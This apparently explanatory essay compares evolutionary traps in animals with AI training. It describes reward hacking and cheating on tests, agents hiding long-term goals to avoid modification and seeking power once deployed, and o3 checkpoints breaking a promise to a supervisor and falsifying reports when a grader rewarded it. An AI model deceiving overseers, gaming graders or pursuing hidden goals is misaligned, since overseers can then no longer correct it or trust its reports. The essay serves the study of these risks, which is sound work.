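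The animal that counts items now loses 20% of its intake. The one that keeps time still does as well as possible, so a biologist might wrongly conclude that it is maximizing its intake. If the patches were as rich as before but nine minutes apart, it would still leave after four minutes, when it should stay for nine. Even success in new conditions may therefore not reveal which rule an animal follows, and the same difficulty arises with AI systems that generalize in unintended ways.

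### Gulls, beetles and turtles

Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on their parent's yellow bill, which makes the parent bring up food. Tinbergen tested what triggers the pecking by showing chicks model heads with patches of different colours. In his original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, though textbooks often cite the experiment as showing that they prefer red. Tinbergen later decided that he had shown the red model too often, and adjusted his figures. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) tested this explanation. When they showed the red model more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it. When they showed all models equally often, the chicks pecked most at red, so Tinbergen's correction was about right.

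Herring gull chicks peck more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near its tip than at a real bill. The rod is a supernormal stimulus, meaning that it triggers a stronger response than the natural object does. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that it resembles a parent's bill as a newly hatched chick first sees it from below. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, found little support for this in a related species. Those chicks chose food that was thin, red or striped, so the response may reflect a food preference. It may also be a spandrel, a by-product of how their nervous system works. The chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience, so they don't follow their initial rule for long.

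Male giant jewel beetles in Australia recognize females by their size, reddish-brown colour and bumpy surface. Some brown beer bottles had the same colour and a band of bumps near the base. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) describes a test by the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, who had found males mounted on discarded bottles. They put four bottles on open ground, and within 30 minutes two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted bottles in all, and none left until the researchers pulled them off. The researchers also found a male that stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals. The test was small, but the males' behaviour is hard to explain if they were tracking their reproductive success. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) reports that the males went back to mating with females after the manufacturer removed the bumps.

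Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea. Street lamps draw them inland, where they die from exhaustion, dehydration, predation or human activity. Adult females avoid lamp-lit beaches when they come ashore to lay. A biologist who knew only that turtles of both ages benefit from avoiding roads would have predicted the adults' response correctly and the hatchlings' wrongly.

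### How often do new conditions mislead animals?

*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) explains such cases as evolutionary traps. A trap occurs when a sudden change breaks the link between a cue and the outcome that used to follow it, so that an animal's evolved response to the cue now reduces its survival or reproduction. If the response concerns where to live, it is called an ecological trap.

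To demonstrate a trap, researchers must show that animals choose an option at least as readily as the alternatives, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well. Robertson and Blumstein's search found 594 papers on the subject. Forty-three papers clearly met both conditions for species with an official conservation assessment, covering 100 such species.

Some of the remedies also show which cue an animal was using. Aquatic insects lay eggs on solar panels, which polarize light much as water does. Adding a white grid that doesn't polarize light stops the panels from attracting them. The grid doesn't change how suitable a panel is for eggs, so the insects must have been responding to the polarized light rather than to their eggs' chances of survival.

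We can't estimate from these studies how often new conditions mislead animals, because researchers look for traps where they already suspect them. *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence*, an earlier conference paper, found only a few solid examples and concluded that ecological traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. Many animals also cope well from the start. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) gives the example of Australian bush rats, which react more strongly to an unfamiliar predator if it is closely related to one they know. A prediction from past selection can therefore hold in new surroundings if the old cue still leads to the old outcome.

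Learning can sometimes free an animal from a trap, but not if the first mistake is fatal or the consequences come too late. A frog that lays eggs in a pond usually leaves before the pond dries up, so it doesn't find out that its tadpoles died. Learning can also create a trap. Seabirds learn to follow fishing boats because the discarded fish rewards them immediately, even though it is unsuitable for their chicks.

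Evolution doesn't guarantee an escape either. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* (2018) describes an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly that did well on a European plantain ranchers had brought to western North America. The butterflies evolved to depend on the plantain, and selection favoured this change in every generation until the ranching stopped. Grass then grew over the plants, and the population died out.

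### Do people maximize fitness?

Tooby and Cosmides apply the same reasoning to humans. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their best-known statement of it, that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". If taste tracked fitness, for example, someone who had eaten too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

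Their main example in 1990 was incest avoidance. For most of human evolution, children who grew up closely together were usually siblings, so a rule that reduces sexual interest in early companions would have prevented inbreeding. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups and seldom married each other as adults. The rule predicts this, even though avoiding such marriages has no obvious benefit for fitness. The evidence is less clear than it once seemed, because Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai reported in 2009 that many people raised this way remembered being attracted to members of their group.

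Contraception is a better test because so many people use it. Sex used to lead to children often enough that a desire for sex, together with affection for any resulting children, had much of the effect that a desire for descendants would have had. Contraceptives separate sex from reproduction, and people readily use them. According to United Nations estimates, the average number of children per woman worldwide fell from about five in 1950 to just over two in 2024. In South Korea it was 0.72 in 2023.

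Many behavioural ecologists nevertheless expect people to adjust their behaviour to present conditions in ways that increase fitness. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that varied social systems could all result from one rule, such as maximizing the number of offspring reared to maturity. They also quote Austin Hughes, who thought that explaining present behaviour by past advantages was a weak method. Hughes had a point, since nobody can measure selection on people who lived 50,000 years ago.

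There is evidence of this kind of flexibility. In 1979 William Irons reported that richer families among the Yomut Turkmen of Iran had more surviving children than poorer ones, as we would expect if people sought wealth to have descendants. But people who simply wanted wealth and sex would show the same pattern wherever contraception was rare. As with the two foraging rules, we need a new habitat to tell these explanations apart, and modern societies with widespread contraception provide one.

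Small families could still maximize fitness if children with fewer siblings did so much better that their parents ended up with more grandchildren. This is Lack's argument about clutch size applied to people. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested it in 1995 with data on about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Children from large families had less education and lower incomes, but men with more children still had more grandchildren. In some rich countries, men with higher incomes have more children, so part of the old pattern survives. That pattern doesn't explain why they stop at two or three when they could afford more.

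This is strong evidence that people don't generally pursue fitness as a goal. It is weaker evidence for any particular account of what they pursue instead, because many combinations of desires could explain the fall in fertility.

### Studying the rule instead of the behaviour

If animals follow rules, biologists could try to predict which rules will evolve, an approach John McNamara and Alasdair Houston advocated in 2009. Behavioural ecologists had built complicated models of the best behaviour in simple environments, and McNamara and Houston wanted them to look for simple mechanisms that do well in complicated environments. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, a later review by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues including McNamara and Houston, applies this approach to behaviour that looks irrational in the laboratory.

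Birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they discovered when hungry over one they discovered when well fed, even if the two are equally profitable. In some experiments they preferred it even when the other source was better. Simulations suggest why such a bias might evolve. Suppose conditions change slowly between rich and poor, the best food differs between them, and the animal can't directly tell which conditions it is in. Hunger is then a sign of poor conditions, when choosing correctly matters most for survival. An animal that finds food more rewarding when hungry will usually learn the right choice for those times. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the animal is hungry, so hunger carries no information about conditions and the bias misleads the animal.

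This approach lets modellers choose which complications to include until the odd behaviour becomes adaptive. Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge that finding one such explanation doesn't exclude others, so they propose testing the prediction that many of these biases are stronger in species that depend on clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazing animals. So far the comparisons are only suggestive. Honeybees and starlings, for example, overreact when conditions improve or worsen, while goldfish, chickens and pigeons don't, but the difference could be due to ancestry rather than ecology.

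### When is an organism like an agent?

Biologists often write as if an animal were an agent trying to maximize its fitness. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines when this is justified. His main condition is "unity of purpose", meaning that the organism's evolved traits work together towards a single overall goal. Most organisms come close to meeting this condition, because most of their genes have the same route into the next generation.

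A fly with a driving X chromosome does not meet the condition, because the sex ratio that benefits his X is bad for his other genes. Tooby and Cosmides conclude from such conflicts that fitness belongs to genes or inherited designs, not to individuals.

An organism can have unity of purpose without having any idea of its goal. A male jewel beetle meets the condition well, since his eyes, wings and legs all helped his ancestors find mates. Describing him as an agent whose goal is to reproduce summarizes well what those parts are for. But anyone who used this description to predict his behaviour would wrongly expect him to leave the bottle.

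A chess program only executes instructions, yet we can predict it well by assuming that it is trying to win, because it compares the likely results of different moves, even in positions that have never occurred before. Nothing suggests that the beetle compares the reproductive results of mounting different objects, so we don't have the same reason to describe it as pursuing fitness. People can compare the results of their actions, but they mostly do so in pursuit of things like comfort, status and sex, which led them to invent contraception.

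## How far does AI training resemble natural selection?

Some people also use contraception to argue that training an AI system to do one thing may produce a system that wants something else. They reason that evolution selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraceptives. The strength of this argument depends on how closely training resembles natural selection. The two processes share some mathematics but differ in ways that matter for prediction.

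### How training works

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine the probability it assigns to each possible next word. In pretraining, developers run the model on a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the words that actually come next. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, but it isn't yet a reliable assistant.

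Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks a sum. The next adjustment makes answers that scored above average more probable and the others less probable. Pretraining and RL both use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score and then changes all the parameters at once.

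In this comparison, the population is the set of answers a single model could give. Training changes the probability of each answer, just as selection changes the share of each type of animal.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average value of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for a step of AI training.

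Let p be an answer's probability before an update and p′ its probability afterwards. Its weight is w = p′/p. Let s be the answer's score for some trait, for example 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let Δs be any change in that score during the update. Write E for an average over the answers, using the old probabilities. The average trait is E(s) before the update and E(w(s + Δs)) afterwards, so it changes by

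E(ws) − E(s) + E(wΔs).

The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average weight is 1. The first two terms therefore equal E(ws) − E(w)E(s), which is the covariance of w and s. This gives the Price equation:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E(wΔs).

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers, and the first two agree with the user.

| Answer | Probability before | Trait score | Weight | Probability after |
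|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The covariance is (1.6 + 1.2)/4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Agreement would become more common even if the grader scored only clarity, as long as the answers that agreed with the user happened to be clearer.

The second term is zero for any trait visible in the answer, because an answer that agrees with the user still agrees after the update. It matters for traits inside the model. If s measured some internal activity, and the update also lowered that activity by 0.1 for every answer, the average would rise only to 0.6. In biology, the second term covers offspring that differ from their parents, as when only half the children of two sickle-cell heterozygotes are heterozygotes.

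### Models that learned to follow hints

Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target, and compare it to the spotted coats of Belyaev's tame foxes. Their main experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Five versions of the training added a hint to each question, such as "My guess is B", and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, whatever the hint said. The researchers ran each version three times.

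They then tested the models on 512 separate sums, showing each sum twice with a different wrong hint each time. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other one. The difference is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the other three versions, the hints had almost no effect. The Price equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every version.

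A simple optimality model would put the dividing line in the same place. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't do the sums gains by following the hints only if they are right more often than that. A model that could do the sums reliably would score higher by ignoring even hints that are right 90% of the time. To predict the outcome, a researcher therefore needs to know what the model can do as well as what the grader rewards.

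"Hitchhiking" is a slightly misleading name for this result, because following hints helped these models score, whereas being green didn't help a ball fall through the holes in Sober's toy. The habit is more like a forager's rule of thumb that works in the usual patches and fails in new ones. Soubki and colleagues also simulated a purer case of hitchhiking, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality determined an answer's reward, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait still became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

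The researchers also tracked features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while training it on school maths problems. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that a separate program picks out. Before training began, they chose the five features most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated and five uncorrelated ones. The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, levelling off after three to five updates. The uncorrelated features ended up close to where they started. The equation's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes from one update to the next. To keep the equation's second term at zero, the researchers trained only the parts of the model that come after the ones they measured, which developers may not be able to do in practice.

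### An account of the past

Despite the correlation of 0.98, the equation doesn't forecast anything, because a researcher needs the updated model to calculate the weights. The equation is also true by definition, so the close match mainly shows that the researchers sampled enough answers. Soubki and colleagues themselves say that the equation accounts for changes and doesn't predict the future course of training.

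Biologists can forecast correlated responses several generations ahead only if they assume that heritabilities and genetic correlations stay the same. AI researchers would need a similar assumption about how the weights and traits will change. The study's closest result to a forecast is that a feature's correlation with reward before training indicated which way the feature would move, but not how far.

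*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives both natural selection and gradient descent from the Price equation. In each, the main part of the change is the slope of performance multiplied by a "metric", which describes how readily the system moves in each direction. For a population, the metric is its variation, so a population with no variation in running speed can't evolve to run faster. In ordinary gradient descent, the metric is the same in all directions. Frank presents this as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The structure also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method, so the fact that AI training fits it gives us little reason to expect AI systems to turn out like animals.

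### Gradients, shared parameters and early leads

Mutations arise whether or not they help, and chance eliminates most of the helpful ones. Gradient descent instead computes which changes would improve the score. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this should make training much better than breeding at removing unwanted behaviour. That is plausible when the grader penalizes the behaviour, but gradient descent is just as efficient at instilling unwanted behaviour that scores well. In the hint experiment, this took only 1,600 questions per run.

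A second difference is that all of a model's answers come from the same parameters. Making one answer more probable usually changes how the model responds to other questions, whereas a fox that has many cubs doesn't alter its neighbours' genes.

RL can also favour one of two equally good behaviours. Under natural selection, two types with equal fitness stay in the same ratio, apart from drift. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, analysed a simple model of RL in which this isn't so. Each update gives a behaviour a push of

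p × (r − r̄),

where p is its current probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The size of the push determines how fast the behaviour grows relative to the others. Suppose behaviours X and Y both earn 1, a third earns 0, and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The average reward is 0.3, so X gets a push of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and Y gets only 0.07. X started out twice as common as Y, and its lead keeps growing.

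In practice, RL estimates these pushes from a limited number of sampled answers. If X and Y start out equally common, chance in the first few samples can determine which one takes over. Larger samples and smaller updates reduce this effect, much as genetic drift is weaker in a large population.

When one behaviour earns more reward than the other, the starting point matters less in the long run. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time and cheating always does. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to make honest attempts, but it shifts to cheating if training continues long enough. Geodesic says these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way. If they do, a model's starting point will have its most lasting influence on traits that don't affect its reward.

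### Behaviours the model never tries

RL can reward a behaviour only if the model produces it. Each run of the hint experiment sampled 12,800 answers, so a behaviour with a one in a million chance of appearing in any given answer would have had about a 1.3% chance of appearing at all in a run. In the extreme case, which Soubki and colleagues simulated, no answer displays the trait, so it can't spread however strongly the grader would have favoured it.

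Training cannot directly reward a behaviour that the model never tries, just as natural selection cannot favour a variant that never arises. But mutation keeps producing new variants, while the behaviours that a language model tries depend heavily on its earlier training. Rewarding one answer also affects others, so an untried behaviour can still become more likely.

### The influence of pretraining

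Before RL begins, language models have already been trained on a lot of text about how people behave and how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text about AI systems matters. They pretrained versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

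The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two actions to choose from. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that could serve an AI with goals of its own.

| Text used in pretraining | Questions on which the invented documents were based | Other questions |
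|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad examples a small one, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to questions that the documents hadn't covered. All the models then received the same further training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI. But the model pretrained on documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so the effect of bad examples in pretraining doesn't simply persist through later training.

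These results show that two models can end up with different tendencies after the same later training. A forecast based only on that training would have missed the difference. However, the later training consisted of example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference would remain after a long period of RL. A model's choices between two written options may also be a poor guide to how it acts.

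### Natural selection or dog breeding?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to the comparison with evolution in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They used human evolution as one example in warning that if training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, that goal may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". They argue that gradient descent won't reliably give AI systems the goals developers intend.

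*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people regularly sacrifice fitness for other things they value, which falling birth rates support well. The second is that a future shaped by AI wouldn't be particularly good if AI systems valued goodness only in the way people value fitness. The second claim could be true, but evidence about people can't show that AI systems will value goodness in that way.

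In the debate *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one commenter replies that humans are enormously successful in evolutionary terms. Humans are certainly numerous, but that doesn't show that they pursue fitness, because sexual desire and affection for children could also have produced a large population.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a different use of the comparison. Some people expect a "sharp left turn", in which training creates a learning process inside an AI system that then improves far faster than training could improve it. They point out that human civilization advanced much faster than human genes changed. Pope replies that humans advanced quickly once they could pass their knowledge on. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and Pope argues that AI training has no such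 bottleneck to remove.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because it excludes any case whose mechanism we understand and know doesn't apply directly to AI. Pope has the stronger argument here, since knowing why something happened is a good way to judge whether it will happen again. But his argument is about how fast AI systems will improve, so it doesn't address the worry about what goals they will have.

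*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* does address that worry. It argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on traits and was never the target. The comparison with evolution then suggests that if developers keep selecting for the same property, such as classifying pictures correctly, AI systems will mostly do what they were selected for. A commenter on the post agreed that calling fitness evolution's objective is sloppy, but still thought natural selection was a reasonable analogy for a system that learns the wrong goal. The hint experiment gives the commenter some support, because the researchers rewarded correct answers throughout and some of the models still learned to copy hints.

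*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* suggests comparing AI systems with dogs. Breeders choose the dogs' surroundings as well as which dogs reproduce, much as developers choose the training text, the tasks and the grader. Most of the resulting breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. A language model can also represent what its developers want, which a dog's genes can't, although the post acknowledges that understanding a goal doesn't mean adopting it. The post concludes that no analogy can replace studying the models themselves.

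A more cautious use of biology is to look for pressures that have produced the same result many times. Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, give the example of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both needed to swim fast. Invertebrates under the same conditions didn't, so even a strong pressure produces similar bodies only from certain starting points. Kulveit and rosehadshar also observe that goal-directed behaviour has evolved in many animals, but most pursue goals only loosely and rely heavily on instinct and habit. They suggest this should make us less sure that advanced AI systems will pursue their goals single-mindedly.

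### Competition between AI products

Companies also select among whole AI systems, keeping and copying those that succeed and dropping the others. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this process meets the usual conditions for natural selection, because AI systems vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish organisms, he expected competition to favour selfish AI systems that seek power.

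Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets Hendrycks's conditions. Breeders often exclude dogs that bite people, so selection has made many breeds meek. The conditions can be met whether or not anyone selects deliberately, but Hendrycks's conclusion depends on nobody doing so. AI development also differs from typical natural selection because companies borrow features from each other and sometimes replace a design completely. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

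An AI system that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would already need to be selfish to want to do this, so the pretence can't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it gives developers little reassurance, because a system could pick up selfish tendencies another way, such as from human text.

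Selection among copies of a system can also favour different behaviour than RL does. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent whose copies can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards only one of these choices, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that made it reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, and each successful copy produces two new copies. An agent trained to maximize its expected reward would always choose the task, but a lineage that did so would die out the first time the environment rewarded following the rule. A lineage in which 80% of the copies chose the task and 20% followed the rule in every generation would grow by about 21% per generation in the long run. The reason is the same as in the argument that bad years favour small clutches.

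In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In an announcement by the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, Müller warns that such systems would be particularly hard to control.

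Boudry and Friederich also think that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources could be very dangerous. The two sides differ over how near such systems are and how much control breeders have. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people still control the reproduction of all current AI systems. He quotes Müller and colleagues' reply that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their "phenotype", or what can be observed from outside. Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years. He also supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

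## Have predictions from training pressure held for AI systems?

Reinforcement learning rewards what a model does, so it can strengthen anything inside the model that leads to the rewarded behaviour. Developers can't tell from that behaviour alone which internal cause was strengthened, just as a breeder who keeps only the friendliest puppies can't tell whether they like people or have learned that people bring food. AI safety researchers have tried to predict which causes training will favour, and have tested a few of their predictions.

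### Early arguments about reward

In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, optimal policies keep an agent's options open under most ways of assigning rewards. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If someone assigns rewards to the four outcomes at random, the agent must stay on to reach the best one in 75% of cases.

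The theorem describes the best policy without showing that training would find it, though some people took it as a forecast that trained AI systems would seek power. Similarly, sickle-cell heterozygotes don't take over the population where malaria is common, even though they are the fittest type there.

Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that we shouldn't assume reinforcement learning produces systems whose goal is reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, so a system can score highly without any concept of reward. Tooby and Cosmides had made much the same point about animals and fitness.

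In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it. Like the beetles on beer bottles, it followed a cue that had always worked before.

The coin agent fits Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 warning about unintended goals, but nobody could have predicted from that warning that this agent would run to the right. Brown and Young (2026) looked for more specific rules in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They studied over 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features of the environment strongly influence unintended behaviour.

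### The behavioural selection model

In late 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen combined several of these ideas in the "behavioural selection model". It treats an AI system's actions as the result of many patterns, computations inside the system that make some actions more likely. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it, but its final influence also depends on how likely it was to be there at the start.

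Suppose a company trains a coding agent and rewards it for passing tests. At least three kinds of agent could earn the maximum reward. A reward-seeker works out what the grader rewards and does it. An agent with a long-term goal of its own scores well so that the company will deploy it without changing that goal. A third kind has only narrow habits, each of which works on one type of task.

| Agent | Score in training | If developers openly offer a reward for a harmful act | When deployed |
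|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Maximum | Takes the reward | May act as if it were still in training |
| Agent with a long-term goal | Maximum | Probably refuses, to avoid exposure | Tries to gain power that would help with its goal |
| Bundle of narrow habits | Maximum | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits |

All three score equally well, so the reward can't determine which one the company gets. Biologists had the same problem with the two foragers that left a patch after four minutes for different reasons.

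An agent that simply tries to do what its developers want may score slightly lower, because graders make mistakes. For example, if a test is wrong, cheating may be the only way to pass it. The invented figures below show what could happen if this motivation lost 1% at every update relative to the other three, which scored equally.

| Motivation | Share of influence at the start | After 100 updates | After 500 updates |
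|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what developers want | 60% | 35% | 1% |
| Narrow habits | 30% | 48% | 74% |
| Reward-seeking | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| Long-term goals | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Selection has almost eliminated the motivation that the developers wanted. The other three are still in their original ratio of 30 to 9 to 1, so a researcher would have to know their starting shares to predict which will dominate. In practice, the ratio may not stay constant, because RL can widen an early lead, as in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*.

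Mallen acknowledges several other limits. Current models often finish RL without using tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. The order of events can matter too. If training penalizes a crude form of cheating early on, the model may never try a subtler form that would have worked.

Developers also test AI systems before releasing them and retrain those that behave badly. This puts reward-seekers at a disadvantage if the tests offer rewards for harmful acts, but it may favour agents that hide a long-term goal. Mallen also thinks the model may become useless once many AI systems are building their successors in entirely new ways.

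These qualifications are sensible, but they make the model hard to refute. Until someone measures the starting shares, a researcher can explain almost any outcome by assuming suitable values for them, just as a biologist can make almost any clutch size optimal by assuming a suitable fitness penalty per egg.

### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

A more testable prediction is that reward-seeking becomes more likely when training includes many kinds of task. A model has to learn a separate narrow habit for each kind, while working out what the grader rewards could help with all of them.

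The blog post *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model in which an AI either reasons about reward or doesn't when it produces each answer, and gets better at each approach with practice. Some of what it learns in one environment carries over to others. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it is more effective at first and the narrow habits don't catch up too quickly. It can also win without an early advantage if the AI gets better at it much faster.

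A simplified version shows why variety matters. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. Practising this in one environment helps a tenth as much in every other environment, while narrow habits don't carry over at all. In a single environment, the habits get 99 times as much practice as reward-seeking. With N environments, each reward-seeking answer is worth 1 + 0.1(N − 1) times as much practice, so reward-seeking catches up when

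1 + 0.1(N − 1) = 99,

which gives N = 981. If only 0.1% of answers involve reasoning about the grader, it takes 9,981 environments. A tenfold drop in the starting rate therefore requires about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in its fuller model, where the boundary is roughly a straight line if both axes are logarithmic.

The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as direct skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker, which the post calls unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that reward-seeking might add little if it depends on those direct skills. The comments also mention arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. A variety of environments might therefore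 favour honest general skills over reward-seeking.

The post proposes testing the prediction on small language models. Researchers would first make reward-seeking more common and give it a known advantage, then train the models in one environment or many. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should be able to take over from a lower starting rate when there are more environments.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it.

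Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework across a range of training pipelines and models, which supports its account of how traits spread during RL. But as with the Price equation, it is easier to explain accurately why a trait spread than to predict which trait will spread next. To predict reward-seeking in a new training run, developers would need to know in advance how much it helps and how well it carries over between tasks.

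### What o3 believed about its grader

Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves the same way as one that wants to help the developers. To tell them apart, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something the developers don't want. They could describe such a case in the prompt, but a capable model might recognize the test and give the answer it thinks the researchers want.

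Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the conflict instead. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that asserted invented facts. One set might claim that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. A second set claimed the reverse. They trained one copy of a model on each set and compared how often the copies used double quotes:

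gap = (rate when the grader wants double and leadership wants single) − (rate when the grader wants single and leadership wants double).

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with leadership and zero if neither affects its choice. The documents have to mention both because a helpful model might otherwise assume that people want whatever the grader rewards.

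The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style that make little difference to whether a program works. The documents set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. With six pairs, three style choices and two directions, they trained 36 versions of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 coding tests.

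On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. The gaps between those three changed much less, so later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on short Python problems, for example, but uncertain on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the early and late checkpoints broke the promise.

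| Checkpoint | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents said leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint therefore behaved more honestly when it believed leadership cared more about finishing the task. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

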